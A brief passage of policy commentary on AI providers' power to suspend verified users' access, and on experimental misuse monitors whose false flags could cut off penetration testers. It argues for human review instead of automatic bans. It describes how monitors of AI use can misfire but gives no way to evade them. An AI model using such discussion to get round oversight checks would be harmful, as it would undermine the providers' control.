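Verified users can lose access too. OpenAI can suspend it at its sole discretion and without a refund, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A penetration tester could lose the tools needed for a contract because a monitor wrongly flagged the work as an attack. The experimental monitors' error rates are far too high to justify automatic bans. It makes more sense to respond to a flag by pausing the request, asking the customer about it, or having a person read the conversation.
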